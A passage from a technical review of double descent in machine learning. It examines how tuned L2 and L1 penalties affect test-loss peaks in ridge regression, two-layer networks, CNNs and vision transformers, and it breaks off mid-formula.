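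A simpler explanation of the second descent is that the network is still learning from correct labels. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that, late in training on noisy data, most of the examples a network newly memorizes have clean labels. These are presumably the difficult ones, and learning them helps on new data. This explanation resembles the two-speed account, with hard clean examples in place of the slow feature. It is also compatible with Kubo and colleagues' finding that networks fit clean examples first, because their networks kept fitting clean examples while memorizing the wrong labels.

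*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates the final layer from the representation, which is the output of the earlier layers. In its example with label noise, a new regularized linear classifier trained on the representation predicted clean labels better than the network's own final layer. The final layer was thus using the representation badly, which fits Stephenson and Lee's success in replacing its weights. But the representation also got worse while test accuracy was falling, so the final layer was only part of the problem. Removing the label noise removed the double descent, and Chou and colleagues conclude that the effect, at least in this example, is a product of an unusual training recipe. They also found that the wrong labels increasingly drove the updates to the final layer during the recovery, which makes it hard to see why accuracy improved.

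## L2 regularization tuned separately for each model size

Almost all the peaks so far come from training without an explicit penalty. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked whether a peak remains when they tune the strength of an L2 penalty separately for each model size and number of training examples. They proved that no peak remains in two linear models, and it largely disappeared in their experiments on neural networks. Their results don't show when overtraining begins, because they solved for the linear models' weights directly and reported only the final error of the networks.

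### More training examples

Their first model has d inputs, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call such inputs isotropic, because they vary equally in every direction. The target is y = β·x + ε, where β holds the d true weights and the noise ε has variance σ². Ridge regression, the usual name for least squares with an L2 penalty, picks the weights that minimize

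(sum of squared training errors) + λ (sum of squared weights).

Let X hold the n training inputs, one per row, and let s₁, …, s_d be its singular values, with zeros for directions in which there are no data. The square s² is the eigenvalue from Advani and Saxe's linear network. The expected test loss is

σ² + E Σᵢ (λ²|β|²/d + σ²sᵢ²) / (sᵢ² + λ)²,

where E averages over training sets. The derivative of one term with respect to λ is

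2s²(λ|β|²/d − σ²) / (s² + λ)³.

Its sign does not depend on s, so every direction has the same best penalty:

λ\* = dσ²/|β|².

This is the 1/SNR rule of the linear network, and it does not change with n. With this penalty the expected test loss simplifies to

σ² + E Σᵢ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ\*).

The proof that more examples never hurt now takes two steps. A new example adds a row to X, and by the Cauchy interlacing theorem the old and new singular values then alternate:

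sᵢ₋₁(old) ≥ sᵢ(new) ≥ sᵢ(old).

No singular value decreases, so no term in the sum increases. To compare the averages, we can draw n + 1 examples and delete the last one, which leaves an ordinary sample of n examples. The comparison holds for every such pair of samples, so it also holds on average.

Without a penalty, a direction with very little data adds more to the test loss than a direction with no data, as in Advani and Saxe's linear network. With the penalty λ\*, a direction adds |β|²/d to the test loss when s = 0, and less as s increases.

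One of their plots uses d = 500, σ = 0.5 and |β| = 1, for which λ\* = 125. Without a penalty, the formulas give a test loss of about 1.00 with 250 examples, 2.65 with 450, no finite value with 500 and 0.50 with 1,000. With a penalty of 125, the losses are 0.89, 0.68, 0.64 and 0.43.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, with any fixed penalty above the best one, λ\*, test loss never rises with more examples. Their proof works for any penalty down to λ\*/2. At λ\*/2, Advani and Saxe's linear network still overtrains slightly, so models can overtrain even when their final loss curve has no peak.

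The theorem holds for every fixed β and every finite n and d. A Bayesian would expect a similar result, because tuned ridge regression is the best possible predictor on average over normally distributed true weights with no preferred direction, and the best possible predictor can always ignore an extra example. For isotropic normal inputs, the expected loss depends on β only through its length, so what holds on average over β also holds for each β. This last step fails if the input distribution is not the same in every direction.

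### Larger models

In Advani and Saxe's linear network, each added weight also increased what the student had to learn. To keep the task fixed, Nakkiran and colleagues let the target depend on a p-dimensional isotropic input through true weights θ, and gave the model only the input's coordinates in a random d-dimensional subspace. The model's size is d, which can be at most p.

The model cannot see the part of θ outside its subspace. Since the unseen coordinates are independent of the visible ones, their effect on the target acts as extra noise. On average the effective noise variance is

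σ̃² = σ² + (1 − d/p)|θ|²,

and the visible weights have a squared length of (d/p)|θ|². Putting both into the formula for λ\* gives the best penalty for a model of size d:

λ_d = dσ̃² / ((d/p)|θ|²) = pσ̃²/|θ|² = pσ²/|θ|² + p − d.

The best penalty falls by exactly 1 for every dimension added, because each one removes some of the effective noise.

The paper's own Lemma 3 has p²σ̃²/(d|θ|²) instead, which is too large by a factor of p/d. The error comes from a step in the appendix that spreads the squared length of the visible weights over p directions when there are only d. The 2021 conference version has the same formula. The theorem that larger models are never worse still holds with the corrected penalty, for which the expected test loss is

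σ̃² + E Σᵢ 1/(sᵢ²/σ̃² + p/|θ|²), summed over d directions.

Adding a dimension lowers the leading σ̃² by |θ|²/p and adds one term of at most |θ|²/p to the sum. None of the old terms can rise, because σ̃² has fallen and, by interlacing again, no singular value has decreased. So the total cannot increase.

The table gives results for a hypothetical case with p = 1,000, |θ|² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and 500 training examples, calculated with the formulas for large models. Always predicting zero would give a test loss of 1.20.

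| Model size d | Best penalty | Test loss, no penalty | Test loss, penalty of 20 at every size | Test loss, best penalty for each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| 250 | 950 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| 500 | 700 | no limit | 2.18 | 1.04 |
| 750 | 450 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

A penalty of 20 gives the largest model a test loss of 0.87, close to its best value of 0.82, but leaves a tall peak at the interpolation threshold. Someone who tuned the penalty roughly on one large model and then used it at every size could easily report double descent "with L2 regularization". The optimal penalty for the largest model, 200, gives test losses of 1.22, 1.23, 1.13, 0.97 and 0.82 from the smallest size to the largest. Only a faint bump remains, although the two smallest models do slightly worse than always predicting zero. In this linear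 model, a single penalty removes most of the peak if it is strong enough. Using the formula from Lemma 3 would raise the test loss only slightly here. At d = 250, it gives a penalty of 3,800 and a test loss of 1.15 instead of 1.12.

The unpenalized column has no first descent. With fewer than about p(1 + σ²/|θ|²) examples (1,200 here), the loss rises from the first dimension to the threshold because random projections are poor features, and each one adds more variance than the bias it removes. The model is still a good test of whether a penalty removes the peak, but it does not reproduce the whole double descent curve.

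### A second example that makes tuned ridge regression worse

Nakkiran and colleagues show that the theorem about more examples fails for some data. Their counterexample has two inputs. Half the time, x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The other half, x = (0, 1) and y is +10 or −10 at random. The best weights are (1, 0), since the second input carries only noise.

With one training example, an experimenter who can pick the best penalty after seeing the training data gets an average excess error of 0.25. If the example is clean, no penalty is needed and the model learns the first weight perfectly. If it is noisy, an infinite penalty keeps the second weight at zero, and the excess error is 0.5, the same as if the model had learned nothing.

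With two examples, the training set contains one of each kind half the time. A penalty strong enough to suppress the noisy weight also suppresses the clean one. The best compromise shrinks both to about 1% of their unpenalized values and leaves an excess error of 0.495, barely better than learning nothing. The excess error averaged over all cases is 0.37, so adding the second example makes the tuned model worse.

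In the formal counterexample, the penalty can depend only on the number of examples, as in the theorems. The noisy input now appears 2% of the time, with targets of ±20. The expected test loss with the best penalty rises from just under 8.157 with one example to just over 8.179 with two. Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 of each figure, so the excess error grows by about 14%. Only one direction is noisy, so the two weights need very different penalties and no single λ suits both.

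### Inputs with unequal variances

Isotropic inputs are rare in practice, so Nakkiran and colleagues also simulated a regression with inputs of unequal variance. Of the 30 inputs, 15 had variance 10 and 15 had variance 1, and almost all the signal was in one low-variance input. Without a penalty, the test loss peaked at about 15 examples and again at 30. With the best penalty for each number of examples, the loss fell steadily as the number of examples grew. Unlike in the isotropic case, the best penalty changed with the number of examples.

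They conjectured that, for normally distributed inputs with any covariance matrix Σ, tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more examples, at any finite n and d. They reduced the conjecture to a statement about random matrices and checked that statement numerically in many cases, but could not prove it.

The paper proves the result for a different penalty. Rescaling the inputs so that they all have equal variance turns the problem into the isotropic one. An ordinary L2 penalty on the rescaled problem is equivalent to penalizing βᵀΣβ, the variance of the model's predictions, in the original problem. (The paper has Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ, which is inconsistent with its own change of variables.) Estimating Σ does not require labels, so unlabelled data could help remove the peak.

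Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, settled the conjecture in the limit where the numbers of inputs and examples grow together in a fixed ratio. Their theorem compares problems with the same signal-to-noise ratio. It allows inputs that have very general covariances and need not be normally distributed, and targets that need not be linear in the inputs.

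The proof uses an average of unpenalized minimum-norm models, one fitted to each subset of k training examples. In the limit, this average predicts exactly as well as ridge regression on the full dataset with a particular penalty, and smaller subsets correspond to stronger penalties. Choosing the best penalty is therefore equivalent to choosing the best k. More data widen the choice of k and lower the test loss of the average for any given k, so the best loss cannot rise. There is no such simple argument for ridge regression alone, because its loss has no simple shape as a function of λ.

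This result holds in a limit, so it does not prove the conjecture for every finite n and d. Patil and Du expect that a similar analysis could yield finite-sample statements, but leave that for later work. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, extended the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data, again in the limit. They also proved a partial converse, that a badly chosen penalty can make the loss non-monotonic.

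In their extension, the best penalty can be negative. With more inputs than examples, this happens when the true weights lie mostly along high-variance inputs and the noise is low enough. The many low-variance inputs already act as a kind of ridge penalty in the minimum-norm fit, and a negative λ undoes some of that shrinkage. When test and training data come from different distributions, a negative penalty can be best even for isotropic training inputs. In either case, a search over only positive penalties would stop at zero and miss the optimum.

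Ridge regression can have no peak and still not be the best method. According to *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026), when the inputs are isotropic, it is the best of the methods that shrink each direction according to its eigenvalue. It can also be the best when the variances are unequal, if each variance level's share of the signal equals its share of the directions. Otherwise, a method that treats directions differently can do better.

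Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed global sea surface temperature maps of 44,219 points each from a small number of sensors by estimating the strengths of 100 fixed spatial patterns. In most of their setups without a penalty, the reconstruction error spiked near 100 sensors, and sometimes earlier. A ridge penalty that penalized lower-variance patterns more strongly eliminated the spike. They set the penalty from the expected sensor noise and the variance of each pattern, which is the λ\* rule applied one direction at a time. The model is linear, but the result shows that the rule can work on measured data.

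### Two-layer networks with a frozen first layer

The 2020 experiment closest to a small fully connected network used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing in ten classes. Nakkiran and colleagues passed each image's 784 pixels through D ReLU units with random weights, then fitted the output weights by ridge regression, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This is equivalent to training a two-layer network of width D to convergence with squared loss and weight decay while keeping the first layer frozen.

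With 500 training images, the interpolation threshold is at 500 hidden units. As the width varied, test error showed double descent in networks with no penalty or too small a penalty, but had no peak in networks with the best penalty. With the width fixed at 500, the tuned networks improved steadily as the number of images grew. In that experiment, the same penalty seemed to be best for every number of images, as in the isotropic theorem, although the hidden-unit outputs are far from isotropic.

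A similar experiment by Sa-Couto and colleagues on 3,000 MNIST images shows the tradeoff. As they increased the penalty on networks with random ReLU features, the peak in test loss shrank and then vanished, leaving a single descent. Training loss rose at the same time because the penalized networks no longer fitted the training images exactly. They report that test loss was much lower throughout, so in this case the peak did not vanish merely because the networks had stopped learning.

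In both experiments, the output layer is fit by linear regression, so the linear theory explains most of the results. The first layer stays fixed, and the penalty does not apply to it.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100

To test networks in which every layer trains, Nakkiran and colleagues used five-layer convolutional networks from the 2019 *Deep Double Descent* experiments. The four convolutional layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, so k sets the network's size. They chose CIFAR-100 without added label noise because these networks show a double-descent peak on it even with clean labels. They trained each network with SGD on the cross-entropy loss for a million steps, using random flips and crops of the images and a range of weight-decay strengths. Large penalties made training unstable, so for each run they kept the network with the lowest training loss in the last 5,000 steps.

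With no weight decay, or too little, test error rose to a peak and then fell as the networks widened. With the best weight decay at each width, the paper describes the error as "largely monotonic", which allows for small rises. Early stopping had not removed the peak in networks of this kind in 2019, so tuned weight decay seems to have an effect here that early stopping does not.

No single value of weight decay was best for all widths, so the smooth curve joins the best results from different weight decay values, each of which may do badly at some width. A researcher who fixes the weight decay and varies the width, as most do, can still find a peak. The result also covers only one architecture and dataset, and in some other networks, tuning one penalty for the whole network has not been enough to prevent double descent.

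### Why the best penalty depends on width

In the random-projection model, the best penalty falls with size because a larger model has less effective noise. In a network whose hidden layer trains, the penalty itself can also change its meaning with width. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed a network with d inputs and m hidden units that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The output weights are fixed, and the hidden weights W train with an L2 penalty of strength λ. The network's output depends on W only through the matrix

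S = WᵀW/√(md),

and rewriting the penalty in terms of S gives it an effective strength of λ√(m/d). The same λ therefore acts twice as strongly in a network four times as wide. To hold the effective penalty constant, the experimenter would have to lower λ in proportion to 1/√m.

Width also caps the rank of S, which is itself a form of regularization. Girardin and colleagues found that either tuning the penalty or choosing the best width makes the error fall with more data at the best possible rate, though either method could still be worse by a constant factor. Their derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and it agreed closely with numerical training of networks with 400 inputs.

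When the penalty is too weak, the peak can be very high. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) calculates that, for trained shallow networks, the excess error at the peak is proportional to λ^(−2/3), where λ is the penalty strength, so a penalty a thousand times smaller makes the peak about a hundred times higher.

A penalty with the same strength at every width can itself produce a peak in test error. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting*, studied fully connected networks with path regularization, which is related to the L2 penalty but acts on the products of weights along each path from input to output. Yu proved that the test error falls, rises and falls again as the width grows, and that no width-independent penalty strength covered by the theory removes the rise. The rise comes from too much shrinkage. Networks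 below the threshold need a strong penalty for the theory's guarantees to hold, and that penalty pulls their predictions too far towards zero. Yu does not claim that this explains double descent in training without a penalty, but it does mean that a peak among regularized networks is not always a sign of too little regularization.

Too strong an L2 penalty can drive every weight to zero. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) gives conditions on width, output scaling and weight decay under which this is the best solution for a two-layer ReLU network. In the experiments, the weights collapsed to zero with SGD but not with Adam or AdamW, so the range of safe penalties depends on the optimizer as well as the width.

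### Choosing the penalty without the test set

The theorems define the best penalty by the expected test loss, which depends on the noise level and the true weights, and an experimenter knows neither. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest tuning the strength on held-out data. This leaves fewer examples for training, which matters most near the threshold, where a few examples more or less can move the peak. Tuning on the test set would keep those examples for training but, as with early stopping, make the result look slightly too good.

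For linear models, Stark and Steinberger estimated the best ridge penalty directly from the training data and proved that, in the limit of large datasets, their estimate gives the same test loss as the true best penalty. This takes less computation than cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly with different parts of the data held out. Their proof assumes that the true weights have no preferred direction.

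Nobody has a comparable formula for networks in which every layer trains, so the experimenter has to train each size at several penalties. Ten widths and eight penalties require 80 long runs instead of ten. If the grid is too coarse or stops too low, some widths get too weak a penalty, which does the most harm near the interpolation threshold.

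## L2 regularization in networks where every layer is trained

Singh and colleagues give a general argument that some penalty should lower the peak in networks of any finite width, even when every layer is trained. They derived it by working out how much one extra example would change a trained network.

### Flat directions in the training loss

Suppose a network has reached a minimum of its training loss on P examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the weights. Each of its eigenvalues λ measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction in weight space. If λ is small, the weights can move a long way in that direction while the training loss hardly changes. For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian is XXᵀ/P, where XXᵀ is the matrix from the section on Advani and Saxe's linear network. As in that section, g is the strength of the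 penalty.

Now add one new example and let the weights settle again. To first order, they move along each direction by the slope of the new example's loss divided by (P + 1)(λ + g). The move lowers the loss on that example. The loss before the move, averaged over possible new examples, is the test loss, so

test loss ≈ loss on an example after it joins the training set + (1/(P+1)) Σ q/(λ + g),

where the sum runs over all directions and q is the average squared slope of a new example's loss along each one.

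Without a penalty, a single direction with λ close to zero can dominate the sum. A penalty of g = 0.001 limits 1/(λ + g) to 1,000, even where λ is 0.000001 and 1/λ is a million. It changes the term for a direction with λ = 1 by only 0.1%. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason double descent is weak or absent under a suitable penalty.

In small fully connected ReLU networks trained for 5,000 epochs on MNIST1D, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue fell towards zero at the sizes where the test loss peaked. The networks had to be small because computing every eigenvalue takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. When the networks were trained with cross-entropy for 40,000 epochs, all the eigenvalues collapsed near the peak, including the largest. By the formula, an L2 penalty should then matter in every direction.

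Singh and colleagues proved that the test loss diverges when the number of weights N is near the number of training examples P. The proof covers only a vanishing penalty, squared loss and a single output, with N and P growing in a fixed ratio. It assumes that the curvature of the network function no longer contributes to the Hessian by the end of training, which is reasonable if the training errors are close to zero. It also assumes that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue ends within a constant factor of its starting value, and that the gradients of the output at the random starting weights behave like independent random vectors without heavy tails.

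This argument is less reliable when the penalty is large, because a penalized network keeps some training error and the curvature of its function no longer drops out. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the test loss, so the loss itself can be high even when the bound is finite. The formula is least accurate where λ + g is small, because one example then changes the weights a lot. For ordinary least squares, Singh and colleagues found that a first-order estimate of the loss on a left-out example differs from the exact value, while a second-order estimate matches it. Past the threshold, many directions have no curvature. Each adds q/g to the full formula, a term that grows without limit as g approaches zero, but the lower bound omits these terms. The argument explains why a penalty helps near the threshold, but not how strong the penalty should be.

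Theory for a network with a trained hidden layer shows that an L2 penalty does not always prevent double descent. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* derives equations for the endpoint of L2-regularized training in a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. With noisy labels, the test error still shows double descent as the number of training examples grows. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that have not been proved.

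Averaging over many settings of the weights also lowers the peak. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), single five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels had a peak in test cross-entropy. The peak did not appear when the predicted probabilities were averaged over eight runs of a noisy form of SGD, which samples many settings of the weights instead of settling on one. This fits the idea that the data barely constrain some directions in weight space, and that a single trained network has to take some value along them, usually a bad one.

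### Test loss as the penalty weakens

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed that test loss can fall, rise and fall again as the L2 penalty weakens. One might expect a U-shaped curve instead, with underfitting when the penalty is strong and fitted noise when it is weak.

The earlier two-feature example shows how. It has a fast feature (s = 1, n = 1, λ = 1) and a slow one (s = 3, n = 1, λ = 0.001), where s is the signal the feature carries and n the noise the model can absorb through it. Each feature still contributes s(1 − a)² + n·a² to the test loss. With a penalty and training to convergence, the fitted fraction is

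a = λ/(λ + g).

Yilmaz and Heckel proved that a sum of this form closely approximates the test loss of ridge regression when examples greatly outnumber features.

| Penalty g | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 3.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At g = 1 the model fits half of the fast feature and almost none of the slow one. As the penalty weakens, the model fits noise through the fast feature long before the slow feature begins to help, and the total test loss peaks near g = 0.06. The loss falls below its first minimum only when g is less than about 0.01. A search over penalties between 10 and 0.05 would therefore select g = 1 and miss a penalty about 3,000 times weaker that gives half the test loss.

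The best penalty for a single feature is n/θ², where θ is its true weight. This is the 1/SNR rule of Advani and Saxe's linear network, where one penalty suited every direction. Here the squared weights are 3,000 for the slow feature and 1 for the fast one, so their best penalties are 0.00033 and 1. Using both gives a total of 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25, against 1.75 for the best shared penalty. The double descent also disappears if the two penalties are scaled together in this ratio.

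### Separate penalties for each layer

A neural network has no list of features to penalize individually, so Yilmaz and Heckel set a separate penalty for each layer. Using squared loss, they trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to convergence on noisy data from a linear model whose input features had geometrically decreasing variances. With the same penalty on both layers, test loss showed double descent as the penalty weakened. Penalizing the output layer more than the hidden layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test loss. In their earlier work on early stopping, they had removed epoch-wise double descent from a similar network by slowing the output layer's training, so both methods restrain the output layer.

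The linear example does not predict when double descent appears in a network. In that example, the rise is smaller with a penalty (peaking at a total of about 3.8) than over training time (about 3.96), because the fitted fraction changes more gradually with g than with time. In the two-layer network, the penalty curve showed double descent even though the unpenalized run showed none over training time.

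Yilmaz and Heckel explain why the usual approximation, which treats the network as linear around its starting weights, fails here. It requires the weights to stay close to where they started, but an L2 penalty shrinks every combination of weights, including those that do not affect the fit, by a factor that approaches e^(−gt). The weights stay close only if the data's eigenvalues are much larger than g, and then the penalty has almost no effect. In the runs with double descent, g was much larger than the smallest eigenvalue.

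The same pattern appeared in image networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, a five-layer convolutional network reached about the same low test error at two L2 penalties, one typical of ordinary practice and the other much larger. ResNet-18 behaved similarly, as Nakkiran and colleagues had seen in 2019. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, the convolutional network showed a weaker version of the pattern. Double descent does not occur with every regularizer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave a U-shaped test error curve on the noisy CIFAR-10 data, with the lowest error at a dropout probability of 0.4.

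Yilmaz and Heckel also combined weight decay with early stopping in the convolutional network on noisy CIFAR-10. Tuned weight decay removed the epoch-wise double descent, and early stopping removed the double descent across penalty strengths. Using both methods gave a much lower test error than either method alone.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether an L2 penalty suppresses overtraining in a network where every layer is trained. Early stopping combined with its best L2 penalty gave a test error well below the best final error at any penalty. At that penalty, test error must therefore have risen again before training ended. Tuning the penalty on final error hides this rise because it selects a stronger or weaker penalty whose final error happens to be low.

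### Networks that kept their peak under an L2 penalty

Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) found in *Can We Avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?* that an L2 penalty is typically not enough to avoid double descent in classification, except in simple cases.

Their simple case was LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and about 267,000 parameters, trained on MNIST for 200 epochs. The harder cases were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, trained for 160 epochs. They mislabeled 10%, 20% or 50% of the training images. To vary network size, they repeatedly deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained. They plot test accuracy, so double descent appears as a dip.

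In the follow-up paper *DSD2*, Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) tried a stronger penalty on ResNet-18. In *Sparse Double Descent in Vision Transformers*, Quétu, Milovanović and Tartaglione (2023) repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

| Network | Data | Wrong labels | Penalty | Dip in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
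| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 10% to 50% | 0.0001 | fades to a plateau |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10% to 50% | 0.0001 | remains |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | up to very high values | never quite disappears |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 50% | 0.001 | moves to larger networks |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10% to 50% | 0.03 | remains |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 10% and 20% | 1 | disappears |
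| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 50% | 3 | disappears |

At the highest penalties, ResNet-18 no longer fit its whole training set, and its test performance dropped too. Misfitting some training examples would not be a failure in itself, because 10% of the labels were wrong and a network that learned only the correct labels would also misfit a tenth of the data.

A dip makes it hard to decide when to stop pruning. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, an ordinary rule that stops when accuracy falls left a convolutional network with 64% of its weights and 60.2% test accuracy. Pruning to the end and keeping the best network gave 74.5%. Quétu and Tartaglione therefore proposed a rule based on how the ReLU units respond to the training data. If a unit is active on a fraction p of the training images, its entropy is

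−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = ½ and zero for a unit that is always on or always off. The average entropy stayed roughly constant while the network could still fit its data, and fell once pruning had taken it below the interpolation threshold. Under their rule, the experimenter ignores accuracy until the entropy has dropped to, for example, 80% of its original value. After that, pruning stops when validation accuracy falls below, for example, 80% of the best seen.

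The rule chooses a network size past the peak but does not lower the peak. It does not choose the number of epochs, so it has no effect on overtraining within a run. Training each network partly to imitate the outputs of another trained network removed the dip itself at all three noise levels.

### Fixed penalties, label noise and pruning

These results are evidence only against using one penalty for all sizes, so they do not contradict the tuned-penalty experiments, in which test error was largely monotonic in width. Nakkiran and colleagues took the best penalty at each width, while Quétu and Tartaglione judged one penalty at a time. The ResNet-18 sweep varied both penalty and size, so a best-at-each-size curve could be drawn from it, but they do not report one.

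The vision transformer results show that a single penalty can be enough if it is strong. The default of 0.03 was 30 to 100 times too weak. The transformer's penalty of 1 is not directly comparable with the 0.0001 used for ResNet-18, because the architectures and learning rates differ, and the optimizers may too. Quétu and colleagues say they trained the transformer with Adam, but a companion paper, *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (Quétu and Milovanović, 2023), lists SGD for what appears to be the same experiment.

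Label noise accounts for some of the difference. The transformer needed a penalty three times as strong with 50% wrong labels as with 10% or 20%, in line with the linear rule that the best penalty grows with the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their convolutional networks on clean labels, so their result does not show that tuning at each width also works with noisy labels. Noise also makes tuning harder. Yilmaz and Heckel's networks trained on noisy labels had two separate ranges of good penalties.

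A strong penalty complicates pruning in a way that does not arise when varying the width. It leaves the weights more alike in size, so size becomes a poor guide to which ones can be removed. Quétu and Milovanović measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. With the tuned penalty, the transformer's accuracy had no dip and peaked at 71.5%, with 87% of the weights removed. Under standard training it had a dip but peaked at 74.5%, with 99% removed. The penalty was therefore only a partial success, since it eliminated the dip but lowered the best accuracy.

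However, a peak can survive a fixed penalty without any pruning. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer fully connected networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained every layer with AdamW for 200,000 epochs on half of the 12,769 possible sums, some of them with wrong answers. Test error showed double descent in width, and stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to wider networks, so the second descent began at a larger width. ResNet-18's dip moved in the same direction when its penalty rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, and Geiger and colleagues had predicted such a shift from their margin argument.

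If the peak in test error moves to larger networks as the penalty grows, it can pass over a network of fixed width. That network's test error would rise as the peak approached and fall after it passed. This would produce the double descent that Yilmaz and Heckel saw across penalties, but through a different mechanism from their fast and slow features. A moderate increase in weight decay could then make a particular network worse, even if a large increase would help.

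Liu and Lu suggest that choosing the penalty well may be more effective than adding units in one case, where a network has to use the same input weights for both numbers. Such a network cannot memorize wrong answers that depend on the order of the numbers. It never fits all the training data, and its test accuracy does not rise steadily with width.

LeNet-300-100 is the most encouraging of these cases for small fully connected networks, because one weak penalty was enough. But each network trained for only 200 epochs, too few to show whether a penalty prevents overtraining or only delays it.

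## L1 regularization and sparse two-layer networks

Researchers have tested L1 penalties against double descent much less often than L2 penalties. Quétu and Tartaglione argued for regularization on the grounds that a network's surplus weights do no harm if they are all zero, and an L1 penalty pushes them towards zero. However, they used L2 as a compromise between limiting the largest weights and making the network sparse (with many weights equal to zero).

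### One weight under each penalty

Suppose that without a penalty one weight would settle at a, and that the training loss near there is ½(w − a)². A penalty of strength λ moves the lowest point to

L1: w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

L2: w = a/(1 + λ).

| Unpenalized weight | L1, λ = 0.2 | L2, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 8.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.083 |

Statisticians call the L1 rule soft thresholding. The zero in the last row comes from the kink in |w|, whose slope jumps from −1 to +1 at w = 0. Moving the weight away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit and lowers the data loss by at most |a| per unit, so the weight stays at zero whenever |a| ≤ λ. The L2 penalty has slope λw, which shrinks to zero as w does, so it cannot hold a weight at zero.

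Plain gradient descent rarely reaches these zeros exactly. Suppose a = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Just above zero the slope is about 0.1, so the next step lowers the weight by 0.01, taking it below zero. Just below zero the slope is about −0.3, so the next step raises the weight by 0.03. The weight keeps jumping between roughly −0.01 and 0.03. A smaller learning rate narrows this range, but the weight still doesn't settle at zero.

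A proximal step avoids the problem by handling the two parts of the loss in turn. It first takes a gradient step on the training loss alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold equal to the learning rate times λ, here 0.02. The gradient step moves a weight at 0.005 to 0.0145, which is below the threshold, so soft thresholding sets it to exactly zero. The next gradient step moves it to 0.01, and soft thresholding returns it to zero.

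With plain gradient descent, an experimenter must choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero, and the blog tutorial *The Shapes of Regularization* uses 0.001. In its network with one hidden layer and 18,944 weights, trained on small images of digits, 1,196 weights fell below the cut-off without a penalty, 5,454 with L2 and 10,412 with L1. The cut-off matters a good deal. In a deeper network of the same width, with seven layers of weights, about two thirds of the weights were below 0.001 without any penalty, and L1 raised that count by only 8%.

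### The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm

A linear model with more weights than examples can fit its training data in many ways. As the L1 penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a single example that requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, this fit is (1, 0), whereas the fit with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4). With P examples, there is always a smallest-L1 fit with at most P nonzero weights.

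This fit's test error does peak at the interpolation threshold. *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error* (Mitra, 2019) calculates the test error for random inputs and noisy targets, using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. With N weights and P examples, the error near N = P grows as 1/|N/P − 1| for both the smallest-L1 and the smallest-L2 fit. Below the threshold, the two fits are identical because both reduce to ordinary least squares. Just above it, the L1 fit still has to use nearly all of its weights.

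Further past the interpolation threshold, the smallest-L1 and smallest-L2 fits perform differently. In one of Mitra's noiseless cases, about 40 of the 200 relevant inputs have nonzero true weights. With 160 examples, the smallest-L1 fit recovers the true weights exactly when the model has between 200 and about 3,000 inputs, while the smallest-L2 fit always has some error in that range.

Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, proved exact formulas for the noisy case, in the limit where N and P grow in a fixed ratio and the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The test loss τ² solves

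τ² = σ² + (N/P) · E[(η(θ + τZ; κ) − θ)²]

P/N = probability that |θ + τZ| > κ,

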